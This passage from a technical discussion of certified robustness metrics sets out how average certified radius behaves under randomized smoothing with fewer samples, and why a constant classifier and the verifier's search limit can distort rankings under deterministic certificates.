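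Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) still use ACR in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, where they analyze how ACR and certified accuracy fall with fewer samples. They extend smoothing to models that answer in text by using another model to sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. They conclude that using a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual samples causes little loss. But cutting the samples from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 2.46σ, so a model whose ACR comes mostly from near-unanimous votes loses more ACR than one with moderate radii.

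These few papers suggest that reporting certified accuracy at chosen radii is now common, with or without ACR, though they are not a systematic survey.

### Which objections apply to deterministic radii

The steep growth of the radius as p approaches 1 is specific to smoothing. A Lipschitz certificate, for example, divides the margin by a constant, so a given increase in the margin adds the same amount to the radius whether the image is easy or hard. Smoothing certificates also depend on the number of noisy samples and the failure probability α, which deterministic proofs don't use.

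The constant classifier is a problem for every mean of radii. Counting its misclassified images as zero removes only part of its advantage, because a deterministic verifier would certify the maximum radius the search allows, M, on every image it classifies correctly. With two equally common classes, its mean is M/2. A useful network with a certified radius of 0.3 on every image has a higher mean than the constant classifier if M is 0.4, but a lower one if M is 1. The search limit can therefore reverse a ranking, as can the number of samples.

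Training for a high mean could favor easy images under a deterministic verifier too. This has been less of a problem because, as Sun and colleagues note, researchers who train networks for deterministic certification usually report certified accuracy at fixed radii.
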